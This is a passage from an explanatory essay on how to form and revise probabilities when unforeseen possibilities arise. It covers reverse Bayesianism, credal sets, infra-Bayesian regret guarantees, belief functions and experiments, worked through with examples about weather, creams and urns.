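| What she discovers | Number of states | What happens to the old states |
|---|---|---|
| Cream a causes a rash | 3 | "Heals" stays whole; "unforeseen" splits into "rash" and a new "unforeseen" |
| There is a cream b, and both creams heal | 4 | Each splits in two, according to whether b heals or does something unforeseen |
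| There is a cream b; a heals and b causes a rash | 9 | "a heals" splits into three and "a does something unforeseen" into six |

New results come out of the placeholder, while a new cream divides every state she had.

Her beliefs start from the Dirichlet process, the model behind the Ewens rule. A standard version combines an initial guess, π, with a weight for that guess, which corresponds to Walley's s. After t patients, an event E that has happened n times gets the probability (s π(E) + n)/(s + t). Grant and colleagues let π be any probability function over her current states, so before she has any evidence, every event that is neither certain nor impossible has a range from 0 to 1. If she never learns of a second cream, her later ranges are exactly Walley's.

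A new cream adds another source of ignorance, because she doesn't know what it would have done to her earlier patients. In the model, she considers every history that fits what she saw. Suppose s is 1 and she has tried cream a on eight patients, healing six and giving two a rash. She then learns of cream b and tries both on a ninth patient, and both creams heal. Over the next 90 patients, a heals 63 and b heals 60.

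| Chance of healing the next patient | After 9 patients | After 99 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cream a | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Cream b | 0.10 to 1.00 | 0.61 to 0.70 |

After nine patients, the upper figure for b is 1 because b might have healed all eight patients who never received it. Those eight results will always be missing, but they matter less as the record grows. Grant and colleagues prove that the ranges for known actions converge to the true long-run values. The proof assumes that, given any record so far, the next patient and the one after that have the same chances. This assumption is slightly weaker than exchangeability.

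A similar result holds for a group of experts who give the same weight to different initial guesses. If one starts out certain that cream a always heals and another that it never does, and s is 1, their probabilities differ by only 0.01 after 99 patients. Many Bayesian results of this kind require the experts to agree from the start about which events are possible. These two don't, but their probabilities still converge because neither holds the initial guess too firmly for evidence to outweigh it.

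Only new actions bring extra ambiguity in the model, which is one limit on what it achieves for unforeseen events. If cream a causes a rash for the first time on the ninth patient, the probability of a rash immediately gets a range of 0.1 to 0.2. This is no wider than the range for healing, which the dermatologist has known about for much longer, because she has a complete record of both outcomes.

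The convergence theorem also concerns events whose meaning stays fixed, but the meaning of "a reaction I have never seen" changes with each discovery. Suppose every patient has a different reaction to cream a. After 99 patients, the dermatologist gives another new reaction a probability of at most 0.01, although every patient so far has had one. She does learn about the fixed event "a reaction I had not seen by the ninth patient", whose lower probability rises to 0.90, but she can't use this to estimate how often she'll see new reactions from now on.

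Grant and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The dermatologist in their model suspects that there are results she has not thought of, but she cannot suspect that there are other creams. She also has no theory of why the creams work, so she can imagine the future only by rearranging what she has seen.

### Is unawareness a kind of ambiguity?

Ranges can reproduce the symmetry Li found between an event and its negation, a feature of unawareness that single probabilities cannot capture. If the woman's range for mist is 0 to 1, so is her range for no mist, and if she prices bets cautiously, using the low end of the range, she will pay nothing for a bet on either. This shared symmetry does not by itself show that being unaware of mist is the same as having the widest possible range for it.

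However, people in these two conditions make different choices. Grant, Meneghel and Tourky report that the economist Asen Kochov has proposed a choice-based test that separates contingencies a person is unaware of from those she foresees but finds ambiguous. Schipper's three contracts can also separate them. A cautious buyer whose range for a lawsuit is 0 to 1 will prefer the contract that makes the seller bear the lawsuit's cost without any extra payment, because each of the others could leave the buyer worse off. A buyer unaware of lawsuits is indifferent among all three. The test of Dekel and colleagues also distinguishes the two conditions, because the woman with the 0-to-1 range learns nothing from "It might or might not be misty", but the sentence could change her plans if she had never thought of mist.

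Ambiguity and unawareness can also occur separately. Someone who bets on Ellsberg's second urn can conceive of every colour and every possible mix, so she faces ambiguity but not unawareness. The woman who gave sun and cloud a probability of 0.5 each was unaware of mist but found nothing ambiguous.

The weaker claim that unawareness causes ambiguity is more plausible. Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2020), in *Ambiguity and awareness*, develop it with the example of a policy-maker facing an epidemic. A quarantine is costly but will work if it starts early enough. A cheap hygiene campaign may also work, particularly if people comply. The campaign's trial results differ between countries by more than chance can explain, even when people complied equally, so some other factor must matter, but the policy-maker doesn't know what it is.

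Grant and colleagues argue that the official can keep the whole range of trial results instead of combining them into a simple or weighted average. Her own country will differ from the simple average in some way she cannot identify. If she gave more weight to the trials from countries most like hers, she would be guessing at the weights, because she doesn't know which similarities matter, and another official could guess differently.

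In the example, the missing factor is household size. The table shows how likely each combination is in her country, with the campaign's chance of success in brackets.

| | Small households | Large households |
|---|---|---|
| People comply | 1/8 (success certain) | 3/8 (success 1/2) |
| People do not comply | 1/3 (success 1/2) | 1/6 (no success) |

If households are small, the campaign's overall chance of success is (1/8 + 1/3 × 1/2)/(1/8 + 1/3) = 7/11, or about 0.64. If they are large, it is 9/26, or about 0.35. A policy-maker who has never thought of household size has one probability function for each case, though she cannot say what distinguishes them, so her range is 0.35 to 0.64. Once she thinks of household size, she can weight the two cases by their probabilities, 11/24 and 13/24. This gives her a single probability of 23/48, or about 0.48, although she still doesn't know how large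 the households are.

Each probability function in a less aware person's set is what a fully aware person would believe if she learned the truth about everything the less aware person had overlooked. When the less aware person thinks of one more proposition, her state space doubles and the number of functions halves. When she receives ordinary information, she conditions each function on it separately.

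Thinking of household size narrows the policy-maker's range, whereas hearing of cream b gave the dermatologist a new and very wide one. The results differ because household size explains variation in something the policy-maker was already tracking, and under the model's assumptions she will know how common small households are. Cream b raises a question on which the dermatologist has almost no data. If the policy-maker had no idea how common small households were, thinking of them would not bring her to 0.48.

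The assumption that a fully aware person has a single probability for everything also excludes Ellsberg's urn, where the ambiguity remains even after she has thought of every possible mix of balls. Unawareness is therefore only one source of ambiguity, and it does not always produce ambiguity. The policy-maker had a range only because the trials disagreed. If all the trials had taken place in countries with small households and good compliance, the campaign would have succeeded every time, and she would have had no range and no sign that she was missing anything.

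### Measures that need not sum to one

In all these models, each probability function in the set still has to sum to 1. Shackle, whose residual hypothesis resembles a catch-all, thought that the residual works only if we drop this requirement. *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) explains Shackle's alternative. A person rates how surprised she would be by each outcome, given her current view of the world, from 0 if it seems perfectly possible to 10 if it seems impossible. She can give several rival outcomes 0, because finding sunshine perfectly possible gives her no reason to doubt that it could be cloudy instead.

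Suppose the woman gives 0 to sun, 0 to cloud and 3 to "??". A friend mentions mist, and the woman gives it 3 without changing the other numbers. If she had used probabilities and reserved too little for "??", she would have had to take some probability from sun and cloud. Derbyshire notes that people tend to reserve too little for a broad category. When asked how likely they are to be late tomorrow, they may give a lower figure than the sum of their separate figures for oversleeping, traffic and meeting someone on the way.

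Potential surprise solves only part of this problem. A misty day would count as unlisted weather, so if mist seems perfectly possible once her friend mentions it, she cannot defend having given unlisted weather a 3. She still had to judge "??" in advance and could get it wrong, though the mistake no longer distorts her judgments of sun and cloud.

The scale also has no fixed link to frequencies or bets. Derbyshire thinks this suits unique decisions, such as whether to impose a quarantine at the start of a pandemic, but it means the woman cannot use her diary to work out whether mist deserves a 1 or a 4. To choose between options, Shackle's decision-maker compares the most striking gain and the most striking loss each might bring, taking into account how surprising they would be. An outcome with no specific content can hardly be striking, so the choice depends heavily on imagining specific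 scenarios. Derbyshire considers this a strength of the theory.

Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, relax probability in another way, by dividing a total "mass" of 1 among sets of states. Mass on {sunny, cloudy} supports "sunny or cloudy" without favouring either. The usual theory puts no mass on the empty set, because it assumes that one of the listed states is true. Philippe Smets dropped this restriction. In his "open-world" interpretation, mass on the empty set supports the possibility that the true state is not on the list.

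Such mass can arise when two pieces of evidence conflict. Suppose one forecaster's report gives 0.9 to "sunny" and 0.1 to "sunny or cloudy", while another's gives 0.8 to "cloudy" and 0.2 to "sunny or cloudy". To combine the reports, the woman multiplies each mass from one by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the outcomes the two sets share.

| | Second report: clouded (0.8) | Second report: either (0.2) |
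|---|---|---|
| First report: sunny (0.9) | Nothing on the list: 0.72 | Sunny: 0.18 |
| First report: either (0.1) | Clouded: 0.08 | Either: 0.02 |

Dempster's original rule discards the 0.72 and rescales the rest, which raises the mass on sunny to 0.64. Smets's rule keeps the 0.72 on the empty set as a warning that the weather may be neither sunny nor cloudy. The warning seems useful if both forecasters are reliable, but one of them may be wrong, and the 0.72 could come from either a bad forecaster or an incomplete list. Combining more evidence also can't lower the mass on the empty set, because the empty set has nothing in common with any other set. A long series of small disagreements will therefore push that mass towards 1 even when the list is complete. If both forecasters overlook mist and agree on sun, there is no warning.

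### Guarantees when no hypothesis fits the world exactly

A learner can go wrong even if she can name every possible outcome, because the outcomes may occur in a pattern that fits none of her hypotheses. Learning theorists call a problem realizable if one of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment correctly. Suppose a coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on. Laplace's rule assumes the coin has a fixed bias. After these 15 tosses, it gives tails a probability of 11/17, just before 16 heads in a row. After those 16 tosses, it gives heads a probability of 22/33, just before 32 tails. More data will not help, because the true pattern is not among the rule's hypotheses.

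*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) argues that realizability, the assumption that one of an agent's hypotheses describes its environment exactly, is unrealistic for agents in the physical world. The world is far more complex than any agent in it, so a set of hypotheses that included an exact description would be too large to use. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes another difficulty, which arises when learners face one another. A strategy that does well against every strategy on a learner's list may not be on the list itself. If two players both use such strategies, at least one faces an opponent whose strategy is not on her list.

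Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, replaces complete descriptions of the environment with partial ones. A hypothesis assigns each action a credal set, which is a set of probability functions. Any function in the set may govern what happens next, and the function may change each time depending on everything that has happened so far. For example, the hypothesis "every second day is sunny, and anything may happen on the others" can be true even if no formula describes the other days.

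Suppose the woman chooses between home and the beach every day, with her usual values of 10 for sun, 2 for cloud, 0 for mist and 5 for home. One of her hypotheses is that the chance of sun is always at least 0.6. If it is true, going to the beach guarantees her an expected value of at least 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Let V be the best such guarantee that a hypothesis offers. Over T days, her regret is

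regret = T × V − the total value she can expect to get.

A good learner does not know which hypotheses are true, but it keeps regret small for each true one. Several can be true at once. If the chance of sun is always at least 0.6, it is also always at least 0.3, though the second hypothesis alone would only support staying at home for 5. Appel and Kosoy point out that the learner's long-run average will be at least about as good as the best guarantee among the true hypotheses. This holds even if the weather depends on ocean currents the learner has never heard of.

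In some classes of problem, regret grows only in proportion to the square root of T, so the average daily shortfall halves each time the number of days quadruples. The algorithms that achieve this may need too much computation to be practical, a problem Appel and Kosoy do not address. Kosoy and Pathak present a learner that runs in polynomial time and achieves nearly the same rate in a special case, where hypotheses are linear constraints on average outcomes. They also show that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so efficient methods for them are unlikely to exist.

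A simpler version of their learner shows how it can manage without a full description. It keeps a guess about which average outcomes each option allows, which starts out too narrow. If the guess contains no outcome for an option, the learner tries that option. Otherwise, it takes the option whose worst outcome in the guess is best. After repeating that option many times, it checks whether the average result falls outside the guess and, if so, enlarges the guess. The learner doesn't need to find out about outcomes that the environment could produce but doesn't, and it may never do so.

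Learners that use credal sets also need a rule for updating them. Conditioning each probability function separately, as Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin do, can lead a cautious person to abandon her plan. Suppose the woman knows that the chance of sun is 1/3 but not how cloud and mist share the other 2/3. Bet A pays 1 if it is sunny or misty, and bet B pays 1 if it is cloudy or misty. In the worst case A is worth 1/3 and B is worth 2/3, so she prefers B. She then learns that it is not misty. The probability of sun now ranges from 1/3 to 1 and that of cloud from 0 to 2/3, so in the worst case A is worth 1/3 and B is worth 0. She switches to A, although both bets would have paid the same in mist.

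*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains how the infra-Bayesian rule avoids this. Each function keeps the weight it assigned to what happened and a record of the expected value from what did not happen. Here that record is what each bet would have paid in mist, weighted by the probability the function assigned to mist. When the woman adds it back, the worst cases are still 1/3 and 2/3, and she stays with B. The drawback is that she has to keep counting winnings from weather she knows did not occur.

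Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind, for simple repeated choices with a finite number of outcomes. It had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents when the odds were unknown. An agent that plans for the worst case should do well on this measure, but the test does not show how much performance it gives up in more favorable environments.

Critics have published most of their objections on the forum LessWrong, whose index page, *Infra-Bayesianism*, lists a "mostly critical review" by David Matolcsi from 2023. The learner assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, which addresses the obvious worry that always preparing for the worst would make it too cautious to act. If a true hypothesis puts a low upper limit on the chance of disaster, the learner can discover this and plan accordingly.

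A more serious objection is that the guarantee becomes weak when the world is more favourable than the learner's hypotheses imply. Suppose it is sunny every day, but the woman has no true hypothesis stronger than "the chance of sun is at least 0.6". Her guarantee is 6 a day. If she stayed at home three days in four, she would average 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25 and have no regret, even though the beach would have been better every time. A sensible algorithm may well do better, but the guarantee does not ensure it. Adding the hypothesis that the chance of sun is at least 0.9 would raise the guarantee to 9, but her results would then depend again on having thought of the right hypothesis.

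Kosoy and Pathak's definition still requires the learner to know in advance the full set of possible outcomes and the reward for each, and to have at least one true hypothesis, however partial, in her set of hypotheses. The woman can therefore have a guarantee without knowing how often mist occurs or what causes it, but she needs mist, or a placeholder that covers it, on her list of outcomes, and a value for a misty day. If the weather she has overlooked could bring a reward of −20,000, a 0.6 chance of sun gives her no useful guarantee.

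## Revising beliefs when an unforeseen event is discovered

Suppose again that the woman has thought only of sun and cloud, and has given each a probability of 0.5, when a friend mentions mist. She now needs probabilities for three kinds of weather, and she cannot get them by conditioning, because it only moves probability among states already on her list.

The woman could discard her old beliefs and start again, but they may rest on years of observing sunny and cloudy days. Most theorists therefore look for the smallest change to her beliefs that adds mist as a possibility. Conditioning also changes beliefs as little as possible. Steele and Stefánsson split it into two instructions: become certain of what you have learned, and leave every probability conditional on it as it was. This is why she kept the 1-to-3 ratio between sun and cloud when she learned that the wind was blowing from the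 sea. If there is a similar rule for discoveries, it has to specify what stays fixed when the list of possibilities grows.

### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø propose to keep the ratios between the old states. An ordinary Bayesian learner strikes out states and shares their probability among the remaining ones in proportion. Karni and Vierø's learner adds states and takes probability from the old ones in proportion, so they call the rule reverse Bayesianism. If P is her probability function before the discovery and P⁺ the one after it, then for any two old states s and s′ with positive probability,

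P⁺(s) / P⁺(s′) = P(s) / P(s′).

If the new states get a total probability of m, the probability of each old state is multiplied by 1 − m. A woman who gives the new state, mist, a probability of 0.2 must lower sun and cloud from 0.5 to 0.4 each. If she had started with 0.7 for sun and 0.3 for cloud, they would fall to 0.56 and 0.24.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on choices. Their states, like those in the dermatologist's model, assign a consequence to every available act, so a new consequence adds states and a new act splits the old ones. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility both before and after a discovery, and connect her choices at the two times with two main axioms:

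- Invariant risk preferences: a discovery does not change how she ranks lotteries with known odds over familiar consequences.
- Awareness consistency: if two acts have the same result in every new state, she ranks them as she ranked them before the discovery.

The second axiom keeps the ratios between the original probabilities unchanged. Suppose the woman values money in proportion to its amount and gives sun a probability of 0.7 and cloud 0.3. She is then indifferent between a bet that pays 3 if it is sunny and one that pays 7 if it is cloudy. Neither bet pays anything in mist, so the axiom requires her to remain indifferent between them after she thinks of mist. This is possible only if sun is still 7/3 times as probable as cloud.

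A similar axiom covers new acts. Each old state becomes a set of finer states, and the axiom preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old states. Since these sets still cover every possibility, their probabilities do not change. The rule also applies when an agent gives positive probability to a state she had considered impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. On Karni and Vierø's account, someone who learns of such a link shifts probability to the states that contain it and keeps the ratios among the rest. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the theory so that discovering a new consequence can also rule out some of the old states.

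Schipper adapts the rule to repeated observations, where it requires that discovering a new type leave the relative probabilities of the known types unchanged. The Ewens rule with θ = 1 meets this requirement in the woman's diary. After ten visits, it gave sun a probability of 6/11 and cloud 3/11. If the eleventh visit brings hail, these become 6/12 and 3/12, so sun is still twice as probable as cloud.

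The theory does not determine m, the probability of the new event. Karni and Vierø reply that standard Bayesian theory doesn't determine anyone's starting probabilities either, and that an observer can infer m from the choices the agent makes after the discovery. This is reasonable for an observer, but the woman has not yet made any choices from which to infer m. With sun worth 10, cloud 2 and mist 0, the beach is now worth 6 × (1 − m), and home is worth 5. She should stay at home if m is above 1/6, but she can't work out from the rule whether it is.

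### When a new possibility bears on the old ones

Keeping the ratios between the old possibilities' probabilities seems right when the new possibility is irrelevant to how the old ones compare. Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that it is often relevant, so reverse Bayesianism, which requires keeping these ratios, is not a general requirement of rationality.

In one of their examples, a man's partner says that she has to work late, and he then sees her enter his best friend's house. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. The example has no numbers, but these would fit it:

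| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Affair | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Warm friends, no party | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Warm friends planning a party | not considered | 0.60 |

The man used to think an affair was nine times as probable as a warm friendship, and he now thinks it is a little over half as probable (0.36 against 0.64). His change of mind seems sensible, even though he has learned no new fact about either of them.

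This does not contradict Karni and Vierø's theorem, which concerns complete states, because the ratio between the man's two old states is still 9 to 1. But "they are warm friends" is a broader claim that is also true in the new state, and most beliefs people care about are broad in this way. Steele and Stefánsson also cite special relativity, which changed physicists' confidence that the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed. That example is less clear because the physicists went on to accept the theory, so ordinary learning from evidence could explain part of the change.

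The numbers in the table suggest a weaker rule, which Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity. It keeps fixed the probabilities that the agent has on the supposition that the truth is on her old list:

P⁺(A | T\*) = P(A).

Here T\* is the narrowest claim, in her new terms, that covers every possibility she knew of before. For the man, T\* is "there is no party". Given T\*, the probability of an affair is 0.36/0.40, which is still 0.9. Steele and Stefánsson think the defenders of reverse Bayesianism had this more basic principle in mind.

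They also reject Awareness Rigidity, because it fails for refinements. Suppose someone thinks a foreign film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy, then realises that its language may be easy or difficult. She gives easy language a probability of 0.8, because the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and thinks that 70% of the easy films and 20% of the difficult ones are thrillers. The probability of a thriller is now 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Her old list of genres still covers every film, so T\* is certain, and Awareness Rigidity would have kept the probability at 0.5.

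Anna Mahtani has an even simpler example, which Steele and Stefánsson discuss in their book. You are about to see the toss of a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Heads, tails and "lion" each have a probability of 0.5. Then you discover that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side instead. If the ratios of heads to tails and of heads to "lion" both stayed at 1 to 1, Stonehenge would have a probability of zero. Its probability should come out of "lion" alone, because both are on the tails side. If you give Stonehenge 0.05, "lion" falls to 0.45 and heads stays at 0.5. Awareness Rigidity fails too, since the probability of a lion, given that the coin shows heads or a lion, is now 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47, rather than 0.5.

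The woman may be in the same position. Suppose she gave cloud 0.5 because half of all mornings look grey from her window, and now realises that some of those mornings were misty. She should take the 0.2 for mist entirely from cloud, which leaves sun at 0.5 and cloud at 0.3. The beach is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.6, so she should go. Under reverse Bayesianism, it would be worth 4.8 and she would stay at home. The right choice depends on what she had been counting as cloud, which cannot be worked out from her old probabilities.

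### Replies to the counterexamples

A defender of reverse Bayesianism can say that "they are warm friends" expresses a different proposition once the man has thought of the party, so no ratio between the probabilities of old propositions has changed. Steele and Stefánsson answer that this protects the rule but makes it much less interesting. The man wanted to know whether the two were having an affair, and to him that is still the same question.

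One could also say the film-goer is correcting careless reasoning, since she already knew about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson agree that she had most of what she needed for the inference, but say she lacked a link because she had not considered that a film's language can make it difficult. Their definition of unawareness is broad, and a theorist who counts only missing concepts could dismiss the party and the film as lapses of attention. Mahtani's coin is harder to dismiss because the example applies equally to someone who had never conceived of a coin with Stonehenge on it.

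Others might divide each example into two steps. The agent first becomes aware of the new possibility and keeps her old ratios, then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step mysterious, because nobody tells the film-goer anything after she thinks of language, and it would be odd for her to learn something spontaneously.

De Canson's *On Algebra Relativisation* criticises the framework behind the examples, in which Steele and Stefánsson limit an agent's state space to what the agent is aware of. If being aware of something means being able to articulate it, a film-goer who can name only thrillers and comedies must be certain that the film is one or the other, and should bet her life on it. De Canson calls this absurd, because someone can fail to think of another genre without believing that none exists. She suggests that the state space should instead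 contain whatever the agent takes to be possible. Discovering drama then splits a catch-all, as discovering short stories did for the recipient of the wrapped book.

This changes where the probability for a new genre comes from, but it does not solve the problem with reverse Bayesianism. The film-goer's discovery about language was already a refinement, and it still changed the ratio between the probabilities of thrillers and comedies.

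Steele and Stefánsson keep only a restricted rule, under which the ratio of A's probability to B's stays the same if Awareness Rigidity happens to hold for both and the discovery is evidentially irrelevant to comparing them. The discovery is irrelevant if A and B are both impossible in the new states, or if their ratio across the new states equals their old ratio. For example, a tenant thinks that new neighbours are twice as likely to be noisy as quiet. When she realises that her landlord might sell her flat, she has no reason to think differently about the neighbours, so the ratio stays at 2 to 1.

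The restricted rule is true by arithmetic, since two parts with the same ratio add up to a whole with that ratio. It therefore gives no independent guidance. The tenant first has to judge whether the discovery is relevant, and the ratio follows from that judgment. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is probably no general rule of conservative revision for awareness growth, because nothing distinguishes the beliefs that a discovery affects from those it does not.

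### Discoveries that come with evidence

People often discover a possibility and learn something about it at the same time. Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* addresses this case with the example of a patient who knows that he has disease A, B or C. His doctor tells him that researchers have found two variants of C, and that his tests rule out the second. The patient cannot condition on "A, B or the first variant of C", because he had no probability for that event.

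Under Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, the agent revises its beliefs as if in two steps. It first extends its old probabilities to the finer list of events without changing any of them, and then conditions on the evidence in the ordinary way.

| | Before the call | After splitting C | After ruling out the second variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/7 |
| C, first variant | 1/4 for both variants | 1/8 | 1/7 |
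| C, second variant | | 1/8 | 0 |

A is still twice as probable as B, because the evidence ruled out no part of either. C was as probable as B but is now half as probable as B, because the evidence ruled out its second variant. The exact probabilities depend on how the patient splits C between its variants, which the rule does not specify. If he had thought that nine tenths of C cases were of the second variant, A would have risen to 20/31, or about 0.65, and C would have fallen to 1/31.

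An observer can test the rule without seeing the middle column. Piermont proves that, if the patient's old beliefs did not exclude the evidence, he follows the rule exactly when two conditions hold. Anything he considered impossible must stay impossible, and an event must not become less probable relative to any other event if the evidence rules out no part of it. In terms of bets, if the patient used to prefer a bet on one event to a bet on another and now prefers the second bet, the evidence must have ruled out part of the first event. Piermont also shows that if each revision in a series follows the rule, the overall change from the first beliefs to the last follows it too.

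Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the agent's awareness grows but nothing is ruled out. At the other extreme, the evidence may rule out part of every event on the old list. Suppose the film-goer learns for certain that the film's language is easy. Before conditioning, she has to decide how likely easy language is in each genre, and she has no earlier beliefs about this.

| | Easy thriller | Difficult thriller | Easy comedy | Difficult comedy | Thriller, given easy language |
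|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One way to extend her beliefs | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2/3 |
| Another way | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1/3 |

Both rows are consistent with her old belief that a thriller has a probability of 0.5, yet the same evidence raises that probability in one row and lowers it in the other. Piermont calls such evidence a paradigm shift. In that case, the rule requires only that events with zero probability stay at zero.

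Extended Bayesianism clearly explains the second step that Steele and Stefánsson found mysterious, but only when there is actual evidence. In their version of the film example, the film-goer thinks easy language is likely but rules nothing out. Extended Bayesianism then gives a thriller a probability of 0.5, as reverse Bayesianism does, so the example counts against both. Piermont's model also treats every discovery as a refinement. It can account for the discovery of mist if the woman had been counting misty days as cloudy or had a placeholder for other weather, but not if her list left mist out.

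How someone learns of a possibility can also be evidence. If the friend who mentions mist wants the woman to stay at home and keep her company, the remark is weaker evidence about the weather than if a fisherman had made it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* deals with this problem for someone designing a contract, when the other party may bring up a possibility to get better terms. If the designer only extended her beliefs to include that possibility, they might fit badly with his reasons for mentioning it. The paper instead applies reverse Bayesianism only to the possibilities she cannot rule out after hearing him.

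### How people revise their beliefs after a surprise

Reverse Bayesianism may describe how people revise their beliefs, even if rationality does not require it. *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2024) tests this in experiments.

In one experiment, 344 students in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 and 36 balls worth 190. They estimated the probability of each prize, and a payment scheme rewarded honest answers. The experimenters then revealed a hidden second urn with 15 balls, all worth 15 for some participants and 375 for others, and poured these balls into the first urn. The participants estimated the probabilities again.

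A real surprise that immediately affects people's earnings is hard to arrange without deceiving them, so Becker and colleagues used two conditions. In one, they truthfully told participants that the original urn held only two prizes, and settled the payments for it before changing its contents. In the other, balls of a new kind affected payments at once, but the experimenters had warned participants that such balls might be added.

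The true proportions of the old prizes fell from 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.32 and 0.48. The participants' estimates fell by similar amounts, about 0.08 to 0.10 for the smaller prize and 0.11 to 0.14 for the larger. The table shows what happened to the ratio between the two estimates.

| Condition and new prize | Participants | Average change in ratio | Kept the ratio exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, 15 | 75 | 0.007 | 23 |
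| No warning, 375 | 75 | −0.039 | 12 |
| Warning, 15 | 93 | 0.016 | 23 |
| Warning, 375 | 100 | −0.007 | 10 |

Becker and colleagues found no systematic change in three of the four groups. In the last group, 61 people moved the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other, which is unlikely to be chance, though the average change was tiny. The result applies more to groups than to individuals, since only 68 of these 343 people kept their ratio exactly the same.

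Hardly any participants allowed for a surprise. Their first two estimates did not have to add up to 1, so any remainder would show that they expected something else. Of the 344 participants, 327 left no remainder, including 182 of the 193 who had received the warning. Some of them may have been describing the urn as it stood, without considering what the experimenters might add later.

In the other experiment, 174 students at Warwick Business School drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns, which held between two and four colours. After every draw, they estimated the probability of each colour they had seen and of any colour they had not. Again, Becker and colleagues found no systematic change in the ratios after a new colour appeared, after correcting for the number of tests. But the software had a button that refilled the previous answers, which may have inflated the agreement. When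 a third colour appeared, participants kept their old ratio in 193 of 427 cases, and in 116 of those they had not changed any estimate.

The participants' estimates for unseen colours fell as they drew more marbles. When they drew a new colour, they gave it and any colours still unseen more total probability than they had given to "any other colour" just before the draw. Some increase is reasonable, because drawing a new colour is evidence that the marbles include it. But Becker and colleagues connect the increase with a known bias, in which people judge a possibility more probable once someone spells it out.

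These experiments test the rule in the case where it is easiest to defend. Adding new balls to an urn cannot change the ratio between the balls already there, so the participants who kept the ratio were right. Their discoveries were irrelevant to the comparison between the old prizes, unlike the party, which was relevant to the affair. The first experiment also changed the urn itself, whereas mist had been possible all along. Becker and colleagues then studied what they call a regime change, where the new situation may replace the old one altogether. They report that people then eventually abandon their old model for a completely different one. This fits Steele and Stefánsson's view that the ratios hold when a discovery is irrelevant to the old comparisons and can fail when it is relevant.

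### What she can expect of her later beliefs

The woman cannot plan how to respond to mist in particular, because she would have to think of mist to make the plan. One standard argument for conditioning therefore doesn't apply to her, since it shows that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who plans to revise her beliefs in any other way. But if she has a "??" column, she can still ask how filling it in might affect her beliefs about sun and cloud, and Steele and Stefánsson argue that only some answers are rational.

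They call the limit Awareness Reflection, after a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 for ordinary changes of belief. Suppose she predicts that between now and some later time, the only thing that will happen is that she becomes more aware. Then her present probability for any event she can already conceive of should equal the probability she expects to have later. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the possible outcomes of the discovery, where Rᵢ means that her new probability function will be Pᵢ⁺. Then

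P(A) = P(R₁) × P₁⁺(A) + P(R₂) × P₂⁺(A) + …

Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale, and some theories make the same assumption about a person thinking a question through. Steele and Stefánsson also state the principle for each outcome separately, as P(A | Rᵢ) = Pᵢ⁺(A). For example, her current probability for sun, conditional on her later giving it a probability of 0.3, should be 0.3.

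The informal argument is that the woman's later self will have all her present information and reason just as well, but will also be aware of more. If she gives "??" a probability of 0.2 and expects to raise it to 0.3 once she knows what it is, she seems to have no reason to wait before raising it.

The formal argument is a Dutch book. Let R be the event that, after the discovery, she will give sun a probability of 0.4. She thinks that R has a probability of 0.5. But on the supposition that R is true, she now gives sun 0.6 instead of 0.4, which breaks the rule. A bookmaker offers her three bets:

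- Bet 1 pays 100 if R is true and it is sunny. She gives this a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so she will pay 30.
- Bet 2 pays 60 if R is false. She will pay 30.
- Bet 3 pays 20 if R is true. She will pay 10.

If R turns out to be true, the bookmaker comes back after the discovery and asks her to sell him Bet 4, which pays him 100 if it is sunny. She now gives sun a probability of 0.4, so she will sell the bet for 40.

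| | R false | R true, sunny | R true, not sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of Bets 1 to 3 | −70 | −70 | −70 |
| Bet 1 | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | +60 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | +20 | +20 |
| Price she gets for Bet 4 | no sale | +40 | +40 |
| What she pays out on Bet 4 | no sale | −100 | 0 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Each bet is fair by her own probabilities when she makes it, yet she loses 10 whatever happens. If her probability of sun, supposing R is true, had been less than 0.4, the bookmaker could take the other side of each bet.

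The bets in this Dutch book depend on whether it is sunny and on what she comes to believe. Any misty day counts as "not sunny", so this Dutch book does not need a complete list of possible weather, unlike the earlier one against holding probability in reserve. The bookmaker does not need to know about mist either.

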